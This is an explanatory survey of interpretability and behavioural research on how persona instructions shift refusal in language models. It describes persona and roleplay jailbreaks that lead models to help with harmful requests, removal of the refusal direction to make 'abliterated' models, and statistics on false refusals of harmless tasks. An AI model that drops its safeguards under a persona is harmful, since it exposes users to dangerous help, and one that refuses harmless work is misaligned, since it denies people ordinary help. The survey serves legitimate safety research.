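# How persona instructions affect refusal and harm recognition inside language models

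## Personas, refusal and how researchers look inside a model

A persona instruction is text that gives a language model a role, such as a warm companion or a security expert. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Chat models learn during training to refuse requests that could cause harm, but a model that refuses a request when it has no persona may give usable help with the same request once a persona instruction is added. Researchers have been examining the numbers inside models to find out what changes.

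If a user says they drink every night to keep flashbacks away and asks for help keeping the habit up, a safety-trained chat model with no persona should decline to help with the drinking and suggest safer ways of coping. A supportive persona in the system prompt, one that asks for warmth and validation, might lead the model to help instead. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a test character told Replika, a companion app, about nightly drinking to manage flashbacks, and the app answered, "I'll support you and help you keep this going." Replika is a finished product, and that exchange had no persona-free version to compare it with, so it doesn't show what the supportive persona contributed. Isolating the persona's effect requires sending the same request to the same model and changing only the persona.

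In such a comparison, the model's parameters are identical in both runs, so the change from refusal to help must come from a difference in the intermediate numbers the model computes from the two prompts. The persona may prevent the model from recognizing the request as harmful, or the model may recognize the harm exactly as it did before and still not refuse. These two problems need different fixes, but the output alone can't distinguish them because both lead to a friendly, harmful answer.

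Personas can both reduce and increase refusal. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, early in a conversation, models with an assigned persona complied with more harmful queries than models without one and also refused more harmless ones.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

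$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attn is attention, which moves information between tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. The running total $h$ is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a late layer can still use what an early layer added, unless a layer in between cancels it.

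The order of the prompt also matters, because attention in these models lets a token's activation depend only on that token and the ones before it. A system prompt comes first, so it can affect how the model processes every word of the request. An instruction placed after the request can't change the activations at the request tokens, only those that come later.

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence in a fixed layout called the chat template, with marker tokens that show where the system prompt, the user's turn and the reply begin. The template's last few tokens, called the answer-start tokens, open the model's turn. They carry no content of their own, but attention lets them draw on everything in the prompt, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from the final one. Signs of an upcoming refusal should therefore appear at these tokens.

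### Where the Assistant comes from

Chat models start out as text predictors. In pre-training, a model learns to continue documents by many different writers, and it predicts better if it can infer who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, as long as the values behind the writing stay the same.

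Post-training then turns the predictor into a chatbot. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. These produce the Assistant persona, the helpful and harmless character that the model plays by default.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character from a repertoire built during pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this with a direct test: internal directions for character traits, taken from a model early in its pre-training, still changed the finished chat model's behaviour in the expected way. Marks and colleagues caution that their own evidence may be skewed, because representations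 that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates. If so, researchers will overestimate the proportion that come from pre-training.

If the selection picture is roughly right, a persona instruction switches the model to a character it could already play, rather than teaching it anything new. Refusal could be one of the Assistant's traits, in which case it may well disappear when the model switches characters. It could also be a separate mechanism that operates whichever character the model plays. Post-training rewards refusals that come from the Assistant, so the model's ordinary behaviour is consistent with both explanations.

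### Directions, probes and sparse features

In most of the experiments, researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a line in the space of activations along which the concept varies. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings.

The commonest way to find a direction is difference in means. You run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations of each set at one layer and one token position, and subtract. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions:

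$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

The vector $\hat r$ has length one and keeps only the orientation. Three operations follow from it, here for an activation $x$:

$$\text{projection: } s = x \cdot \hat r \qquad \text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha r \qquad \text{projection removal: } x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Projection measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Steering pushes the activation along the direction by an amount the experimenter sets with $\alpha$. Projection removal deletes only the part of the activation that lies along the direction. Steering and removal often also differ in where they are applied. Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer but removed the direction at every layer and token, so that the model could never represent it.

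Subtracting the two averages can't show whether the resulting direction represents harm or refusal, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones. This ambiguity matters throughout the study of personas. To isolate refusal, Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every layer and every answer-start position, then kept the one that best removed refusal when deleted and best produced it when added. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) has since reported a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

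A probe gets at a direction by training. It is a small classifier or regression of the form

$$\hat y = g(w \cdot x + b),$$

and the training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $\hat y$ matches labels that the researcher supplies, such as "harmful" or "harmless". The function $g$ converts the score into a probability, or does nothing if the target is a plain number. The weights $w$ are themselves a direction, and researchers can steer with them.

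Sparse features need no labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

$$x \approx Dz, \qquad z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

Each column of $D$ is one feature's direction, and each number in $z$ is how strongly that feature is active. The $\lambda$ term penalises activity, so most of $z$ stays at zero. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. This can reveal concepts nobody thought to label. But Barez and colleagues note that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. They also note that methods that use labelled examples tend to do better when you already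 know which concept you're looking for.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Say two harmful prompts give activations $(3, 6)$ and $(5, 4)$, and two harmless ones give $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$. The averages are $(4, 5)$ and $(1, 1)$, so

$$r = (3, 4), \qquad \lVert r \rVert = 5, \qquad \hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

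The harmful average projects to $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6.4$ and the harmless one to $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. If a harmful request with a persona instruction has activation $(2, 1)$, its projection is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0$, which is close to the harmless average.

Steering with $\alpha = 1$ gives $(2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5)$, which projects to 7.0, a little past the harmful average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the activation would project to 4.5, between the two groups.

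Projection removal gives $(2, 1) - 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection onto $\hat r$ is zero. This is below the harmless average of 1.4, so removal puts the activation somewhere that neither kind of prompt would, rather than making the request look like an ordinary harmless one. The remaining vector is at right angles to $\hat r$. If the model keeps a second copy of the harm signal in that direction, removal doesn't change it.

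### Reading a signal and changing it

A projection or a probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe two ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. It may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the vocabulary of harmful prompts, or it may detect the concept itself even though no later layer uses it. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. A small difference suggests that the probe's accuracy reflects its own ability to fit labels more than what the model represents.

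Researchers test whether a signal causes a behaviour by changing the signal and observing whether the behaviour changes. A direction is sufficient to produce refusal if adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and refusal depends on it if removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues found both effects across 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the direction they identified counts as more than a correlate of refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a causal claim should specify which intervention it concerns and which output that intervention should change.

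Interventions can also mislead, though less easily. A deletion may have no effect only because the model holds another copy of the deleted information. A push may change the model's behaviour through a route that the model never uses on its own, especially when the push is large. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) also delete a random direction at the same layer, to check whether any deletion would have the same effect. They sort replies into refusals, real compliance and incoherent text, because a simple count of refusals would not distinguish incoherent replies from helpful ones.

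Patching is a gentler intervention. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) run a request with and without a given piece of role-play, record the activations at the answer-start tokens, and swap them between the runs. Because the model produced these activations itself for that request, patching is less likely to push it into a state it would never normally reach.

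Explaining why a persona changes refusal requires causal evidence, but some other uses do not. For example, a monitor that flags dangerous states only has to be right about when they occur.

### Five explanations and the measurements that separate them

The competing explanations can be true at the same time, and a supportive persona may well work differently from a villainous one. But the explanations predict different measurements at the request tokens, where a harm signal should form, and at the answer-start tokens, where a refusal signal should form.

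On the first account, *lost recognition*, the persona prompt changes how the model processes the request so that the harm signal never forms, leaving no harm signal to trigger refusal. The harm reading at the request tokens should then fall to the level of a harmless request, and adding the harmfulness direction back at those tokens should restore refusal. The abstract of *HARC* (2026) partly fits this account, since it describes attacks as suppressing the harmfulness and refusal directions before the reply begins. A low reading isn't enough to show lost recognition, because a persona can shift all activations together, and a probe built from persona-free data may then misread them all. The reading should therefore be compared with that of a closely matched harmless request under the same persona.

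Under the *charitable reading* account, the model processes the request fully but takes the user or the purpose to be innocent. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Who's asking?* for the user persona, the model's internal picture of who is asking, in Llama 2 13B chat. A harm probe's score would drop under both this account and lost recognition, so the probe can't distinguish them. To do that, researchers need to recover how the model interpreted the request. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes, which moves a token's activation into a new prompt and has the model put it into words. If the words describe a legitimate purpose, the model has interpreted the request as innocent rather than simply failed to register the harm. The effect should also be strongest for ambiguous requests and weaken when experimenters steer the user persona back.

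Suppose instead that the harm reading at the request holds up. Then the break may lie between recognition and refusal, a *weakened link*. Chowdhury and colleagues built a measure for this. They take the average difference between harmful requests and their harmless twins, first plain ($r$) and then inside the role-play ($\delta$), and compute how much of the plain difference remains:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

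The formula omits only a tiny constant that keeps the denominator from reaching zero. With $r = (3, 4)$ as before and a role-play difference of $\delta = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\rho$ is $5/25 = 0.2$, so a fifth of $r$ remains under role-play. A value near 1 at the request tokens and a much lower one at the answer-start tokens indicate a weakened link. To test this causally, researchers can add the missing part, $r - \delta = (2.4, 3.2)$, at the answer-start tokens and see whether refusal returns. Because $\rho$ compares group averages, it can't be used to diagnose a single conversation.

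In *blocked expression*, the failure comes later still. The refusal signal forms at the answer-start tokens in the middle layers, but the late layers fail to turn it into words. A strong refusal reading followed by a compliant reply would be evidence for this, as would a particular pattern of steering results. If the only problem were a weak link, adding the refusal direction in an early layer should restore refusal. If something late is blocking expression, the early addition should fail, while adding the refusal direction late, or deleting the persona's direction late, should work. Zhong and Li argue for blocked expression from this kind of test in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They induced the persona by steering, so it remains open whether a written persona instruction acts at the same point.

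In the last account, *changed valuation*, every earlier stage works. The model represents the request as harmful, but under the new persona it evaluates harm as good. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes description from evaluation: an ice cream can register as cold or as good. The researchers trained a probe to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, then tested whether the probe's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks reverses under an evil persona. If changed valuation is correct, the measured representation of harm should stay steady while the preference ranking reverses. To rule out the conversation's wording as the cause of the reversal, they ran the same analysis on a separate text-encoding model, which processes the words but doesn't play the persona. Letting the model choose freely between tasks provides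 a behavioural check. A model with reversed preferences has a reason to pick a harmful task when a harmless one is available, whereas a model with a weak link or a blocked refusal does not. Under a supportive persona, the change is probably milder, with harm still counting against the request but pleasing the user counting for more.

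## What persona prompts do to refusal rates

Behavioural studies compare how often a model refuses with and without a persona. Personas can reduce refusals sharply. In *PersonaHate* (2026), persona prompts cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on requests for hateful text from 96.2% to 29.5%, but Claude-3-Haiku's only fell from 100% to 87.7%. In other experiments personas increase refusals, so an explanation of what happens inside the model has to account for both effects.

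### Proper refusals and false ones

A model can refuse a harmful request (a proper refusal) or a harmless one (a false refusal). A single refusal rate can mislead because a persona that reduces proper refusals makes the model more dangerous, while one that reduces false refusals makes it more useful. XSTest, a common test set, has 250 safe prompts that look alarming ("How do I kill a python script?") and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them ("How do I kill my neighbor?").

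Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people who must pick out a faint signal, combines the two rates. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusal. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

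where $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A high $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests well. A high $c$ means that it is reluctant to refuse anything.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its $d'$ is 2.56 and its $c$ is 0. If a persona moves the rates to 70% and 2%, $d'$ is 2.58 and $c$ is 0.76. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but it is less likely to refuse either kind. If the persona moves the rates to 70% and 30% instead, $c$ stays at 0 and $d'$ drops to 1.05.

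Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with system prompts that set priorities, such as answering directly or refusing anything that may enable harm. The type of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in $c$ (willingness to refuse) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for $d'$ (ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones). All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. The prompts did not assign personas, and the three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Still, given this result, the natural first guess when a system prompt changes refusal rates is that it changed the model's willingness to refuse.

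*Persistent Personas?* used XSTest and found an early rise in both harmful compliance and false refusal, which doesn't fit that guess as easily. When $H$ falls and $F$ rises, $d'$ has to fall. But these rates are averages over seven models and eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. If some characters made the models more likely to refuse any request and others made them less likely to, the averages could show this pattern even if no single character made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

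### Harmless tasks and social identities

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured only false refusal. The researchers gave 16 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families three harmless classification tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating a text's politeness, and rating its offensiveness. The prompts mentioned one of 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, in nine different wordings, and each model answered between 30,000 and 50,000 prompts per task.

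With a persona in the prompt, the models refused an average of 1.4% of the logic items, 5.6% of the politeness items and 14.7% of the offensiveness items. Refusal rates varied greatly between models. These are the offensiveness results for the models with the clearest persona effects; the middle column is the first minus the third.

| Model | Refusals with a persona | Refusals without | Difference (points) |
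|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 87.4% | 75.0% | 12.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.3% | 0% | 17.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 13.2% | 0.0% | 13.2 |
| Gemma2-27B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 3.8 |

Llama2-13B has by far the highest refusal rate, but personas don't explain most of it, since the model refused three quarters of the items even with no persona. Qwen1.5-32B refused only when given a persona.

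Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas affect refusal less as models become more capable. The effect nearly vanishes in the later Llama and Qwen models. With a persona, Llama3.1-8B refused 6.1% of the offensiveness items, Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1% and Qwen2.5-32B refused none. But capability may not explain the change. Qwen1.5-32B refused far more than the 7-billion-parameter version, which refused 0.4%, and refusals in the Gemma family rose from 0.2% in the first 7-billion-parameter model to 13.2% in Gemma2-9B. Between Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, total refusals fell by almost three quarters while the persona's contribution grew slightly. These differences look more like the result of how developers trained particular models. When the researchers ranked the influences on refusal statistically, the choice of model came first, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

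Some personas drew many more refusals than others. Averaged over the politeness and offensiveness tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for "a Black person", 12.3% for "a White person" and 8.3% for "a Muslim person", against 4.3% for "a man" and 4.2% for "an able-bodied person". The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. The listed prompts for the logic task ask how, say, a Black person would classify the sentences, rather than telling the model to be that person, and a model could well refuse that as a request to stereotype. The high rate for "a White person" fits this reading, although "an Asian person" was not among the five personas with the highest rates.

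The answer format had a surprisingly strong effect on refusals in some models. A third of the prompts let the model reply freely, a third told it to answer only with the label, and a third also told it that it had to pick one. On the free-reply offensiveness prompts, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0% of the time and Gemma2-9B 39.7%. Each figure is three times the model's overall rate, so practically all of its refusals came from the free-reply prompts and almost none from the prompts that told it to answer only with the label.

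### One persona, opposite effects

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, tested requests that invite harm. They asked four models (Qwen-Turbo, Ernie-4.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard) to say something about each of 240 social groups in China, using six templates that ranged from "something good" to "something toxic". The system prompt either told the model to speak exactly like one of 87 personas or assigned no persona. They collected three replies to every combination, about 1.48 million texts in total.

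The simplest personas were "a good person", "a normal person" and seven unpleasant ones, such as "a hateful person". Compared with no persona, all three types lowered refusal in Qwen and Ernie and raised it in DeepSeek. Hunyuan refused less as a good or normal person and more as an unpleasant one. The researchers estimated these effects on a log-odds scale, where a small absolute rise from a low base can look big. DeepSeek refused only about 7% of the time on the first attempt in a separate repetition test, so its increase may look bigger than it was, but it was still in the opposite direction from the changes in Qwen and Ernie.

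Two measurement choices affect how far the reported effect sizes can be trusted. Liu and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model refused in all three attempts. If the attempts are independent, a fall in the refusal rate per attempt from 90% to 80% would be measured as a fall from 73% to 51%. They also trained their refusal detector on Qwen's replies and used it on all four models, so it may miss refusals that other models phrase differently, perhaps in character.

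They separately scored the toxicity of the answers models gave, and these scores didn't follow the refusal rates. Unpleasant personas made the answers more toxic in all four models, including DeepSeek, which refused more often under the same personas. Among the simple personas, "a good person" reduced Qwen's refusals the most but didn't systematically increase toxicity. A model playing a good person may give a mild answer when asked for something bad about a group, so answering a request that invites harm doesn't always produce a harmful reply.

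### Two opposite personas, one effect

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports refusals that Bose came across by accident while re-running classic psychology experiments on language models. One was the minimal-group experiment, which tests whether people favour their own group even when the grouping is trivial. The model had to divide points between members of two groups. Some prompts used the textbook version, with admirers of the painters Klee and Kandinsky, and others used nonsense groups assigned by coin flip. The system prompt either named the experiment or described a routine task.

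It could also open with one sentence of personality. The agreeable persona was warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony; the disagreeable one was skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B refused at these rates, with 160 trials in each cell:

| Version of the task | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters, experiment not named | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
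| Painters, experiment named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Coin flip, experiment not named | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Coin flip, experiment named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Dividing points in a made-up game harms nobody, so refusing to do it is a false refusal. Personas reduced false refusals here, whereas the identities in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' prompts increased them. The two personas here are near opposites, and if the skeptical, disagreeable one lowered refusal as much as the warm one, warmth can't be the cause. Either the two persona sentences share something less obvious, or having any identity is enough. Bose proposes testing this by giving the model a name with no traits, which nobody had yet tried on this task.

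A sentence naming the experiment, which doesn't describe who the model is, also changed the refusal rate by more than nine points when there was no persona. Refusals rose for the painters and fell for the coin flip.

Bose nearly missed all of these refusals because they contained curly apostrophes and the software searched for straight ones, so the replies were first recorded as unreadable output. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also detected refusals by matching opening phrases. This method can also count too many replies as refusals. For example, it counts "as an AI, I have no opinions" as a refusal even though the model may not have classified the request as harmful.

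### The neutral-instruction control

A persona prompt gives the model both an identity and another instruction to follow. Chat models learn to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these two aims can conflict.

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, shows that adding neutral instructions unrelated to a harmful goal lowered refusal of that goal in models of several types and sizes. A persona could therefore lower refusal simply by being one more instruction.

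A fair test needs at least three conditions: no added instruction, a neutral instruction, and the persona. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests with no added instruction, 75% with a neutral one about how to write dates, and 60% with a persona. The usual comparison, between the persona and no instruction, would attribute the whole 30-point fall to the persona, even though a neutral instruction alone caused half of it. The neutral text should match the persona's length and position in the prompt, and should require similar effort throughout the reply, because speaking exactly like a character takes much more work than formatting dates. Testing several wordings of each would reduce the influence of any one odd sentence.

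Bose suggests a bare name as the control, which separates the effect of having an identity from the effect of having particular traits. A name is still an added instruction, though, so it needs its own neutral comparison.

The studies by Plaza-del-Arco, Liu, Bose and their colleagues all compared personas with no persona, without a neutral instruction as a control. In the workshop paper, neutral instructions lowered refusal, so they can't easily explain why personas raised it in DeepSeek, or why naming a social group raised false refusal in Gemma2-9B. Comparisons between personas are also safer than comparisons with no persona. Hunyuan refused less as a good person and more as an unpleasant one, although the surrounding instruction was the same, so the content of the persona must have mattered. The missing control matters most for the drops in refusal in Qwen, Ernie and gpt-oss-120B. Bose's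 model had other instructions in every condition, which makes the confound less severe there but doesn't remove it.

The workshop paper's internal analysis covers one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. It uses differences in mean activations to find directions related to refusal, harm and the presence of instructions, then compares the subspaces they span (all the combinations of those directions). Across layers, these subspaces held partly overlapping and partly separate information about harm and instructions. Neutral instructions also appeared to shift the geometry of refusal. Consistent with this, a steering vector computed from prompts without instructions did not restore refusal when a neutral instruction was present, whereas vectors related to instructions rather than refusal did.

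A refusal direction derived from plain prompts may stop working under a persona only because the prompt now contains an instruction, so its failure alone doesn't show an effect specific to personas. This caution applies less directly to Zhong and Li's tests, which used no written persona instruction. The success of the instruction-related vectors is harder to interpret, because they may either undo the neutral instruction's effect or produce refusals by a route the model doesn't normally use.

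### Why the counts can't identify the cause

A fall in refusals would fit all five explanations, even in a well-controlled experiment. Under the agreeable persona, gpt-oss-120B might no longer recognize dividing points by group as discrimination, or it might recognize it as strongly as before but give more weight to cooperating. Both would produce the same refusal rate in the table.

Separating $d'$ from $c$ doesn't fully identify why refusals change, because $d'$ describes the model's refusals rather than its recognition of harm. Lost recognition would lower $d'$, but so would a weakened link between recognition and refusal, since in both cases harmful and harmless requests look more alike by the time the model starts its reply. Blocked expression could suppress both proper and false refusals and be mistaken for a change in willingness. Researchers need a measure of harm recognition that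 doesn't depend on whether the model refuses, so that they can distinguish failing to recognize harm from recognizing it and answering anyway.

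## Refusal and harm recognition as separate internal signals

Experiments published in 2025 separated the internal signal for refusal from the one for harm recognition. Researchers had found the refusal signal first, in 2024, as a direction that controls refusal, and many people had assumed it was also a harm signal.

### The refusal direction and what people took it to mean

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that removing one direction turns refusal off and adding it turns refusal on. Anyone can make the removal permanent by editing a model's weights, and people have since published these "abliterated" versions of most major open-weight model families.

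The refusal direction may not represent harmfulness, even though the method for finding it starts from prompts that researchers have labelled harmful or harmless, and the refusals that steering produces often mention danger. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) added the direction while Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, processed a question about getting a client to pay for a service. The model refused and warned about fraud and extortion. As Lee and colleagues acknowledged in the comments on their post, models tend to write a plausible justification for whatever refusal they have begun, so the warning doesn't show that adding the direction made the model represent the request as dangerous.

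In 2024, Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead, and cited earlier work that already distinguished harmfulness from refusal. They didn't claim that the harmfulness of a text is a single linear feature, though a later forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, says its writer had taken their result to imply this.

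Ordinary prompts can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal, because the two nearly always occur together. The model's mistakes are more informative because they separate the two, as when it refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

### Two token positions and four kinds of instruction

Jiachen Zhao and colleagues based *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (July 2025) on those mistakes. They worked with chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first observed that the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's instruction were deleted, even though the instruction was intact. Some of what produces a refusal must therefore form at those tokens.

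So they compared activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, which is the final answer-start token. They sorted plain instructions, with no jailbreak wording, into four kinds: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmful ones that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The first two kinds, where the model behaved as intended, served as reference clusters. For any other activation $h$, one can then compute

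$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

where $\mu$ is a cluster's average and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). A positive score puts the activation nearer the refused harmful cluster. The mistakes fell on different sides at the two positions:

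| Kind of instruction | Nearer cluster at the last instruction token | Nearer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the last token of the instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt group by whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake, accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, grouped by harmfulness in all three models. Measuring harm recognition a few tokens away may therefore capture something else.

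The researchers raise another possible explanation for the right-hand column. The model may accept some harmful instructions because, by the last token, it has misjudged them as harmless. The clusters at that token would then still reflect the model's assessment of harmfulness, even where that assessment is wrong. Ruling this out requires an intervention.

They extracted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions were about 84 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.1). Yet adding either one made all three models refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals would not distinguish their effects.

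### The reply inversion task

To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to opposite words. They appended a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognizes harm should now begin with a word of agreement, while a push towards refusal should still favour "No". Their slides illustrate the outcome with a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb:

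| Request | No steering | Steering on harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Steering on harmfulness changes the model's verdict in both rows. For harmless requests, adding the refusal direction mostly doesn't change the verdict. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" is both the correct verdict on a harmless request and a typical way to begin a refusal.

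The harmful row is stronger evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm. If it did, adding it to a harmful request should have kept the answer at "Certainly", but the answer became "No". The direction apparently pushes the model towards words of refusal even when those words mean that a dangerous request is safe. A "No" under refusal steering is therefore a poor guide to the model's judgment, and the harm signal may well have survived.

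In the comments on a LessWrong post summarizing *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, since a true refusal would mean declining to answer. On this view, the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, which perhaps undermined the claim that it mediates refusal at all. One of the researchers replied that the direction is named for its function. Steering along it elicits words such as "No" or "Sorry", and the context determines whether those words amount to declining. The researcher granted that this may be shallower than a true refusal, and considered it an open question whether models represent the idea of declining or only the habit of producing certain words. If the model were not forced to choose an answer, the researcher expected mixed results, with the model sometimes ignoring the harm question and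 declining to answer.

The objection seems right about the name, but it doesn't undermine the separation between refusal and harm recognition. If anything, it limits what we can learn about personas from a refusal reading. A companion character might turn down a request by changing the subject, without saying "sorry" or "I can't", and a direction tied to stock refusal words could miss that refusal.

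Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around refusal. The prompts generally lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some of them. The harmfulness signal was also largely unchanged after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. A model can therefore still recognise harm when its behaviour has changed completely, at least when the change comes from training or from certain jailbreaks, but role-play needs to be tested separately.

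### The separation in other models

Later work finds the same two signals in different kinds of model, but the connection between the signals varies. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured them in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, whose models reason at length before answering. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal readings was 0.16. Harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart on the harmfulness reading ($d'$ = 5.01), so the two groups barely overlapped. Unlike the $d'$ that Gupta and Tanwisuth computed from refusal rates, this one comes from activations, so it doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

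The same work compared what refusal depends on in four models. Refusal followed the harm signal in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in GPT-OSS. Interventions supported this in OLMo, but the evidence in GPT-OSS was only correlational. Refusal in a third model depended on broader moral content, and the results for the fourth were ambiguous. A model can evidently have a clear harm signal and still base its refusals on something else.

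*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a much fainter harm signal in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, by only 0.95 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, and its size grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass, the effect disappeared before the output. Adding harmfulness did produce refusals in the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The two methods differ in several ways, so the models may not be the reason for the different results, but the disagreement is a good reason to check the link between harm recognition and refusal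 in each model before relying on it.

### Three stages from request to refusal

Lee and colleagues proposed a rough sequence connecting the signals. In the early and middle layers, the model computes from the prompt whether to refuse. In the middle layers, it adds the result to the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across tokens. In the late layers, a strong enough signal along that direction leads the model to generate a refusal.

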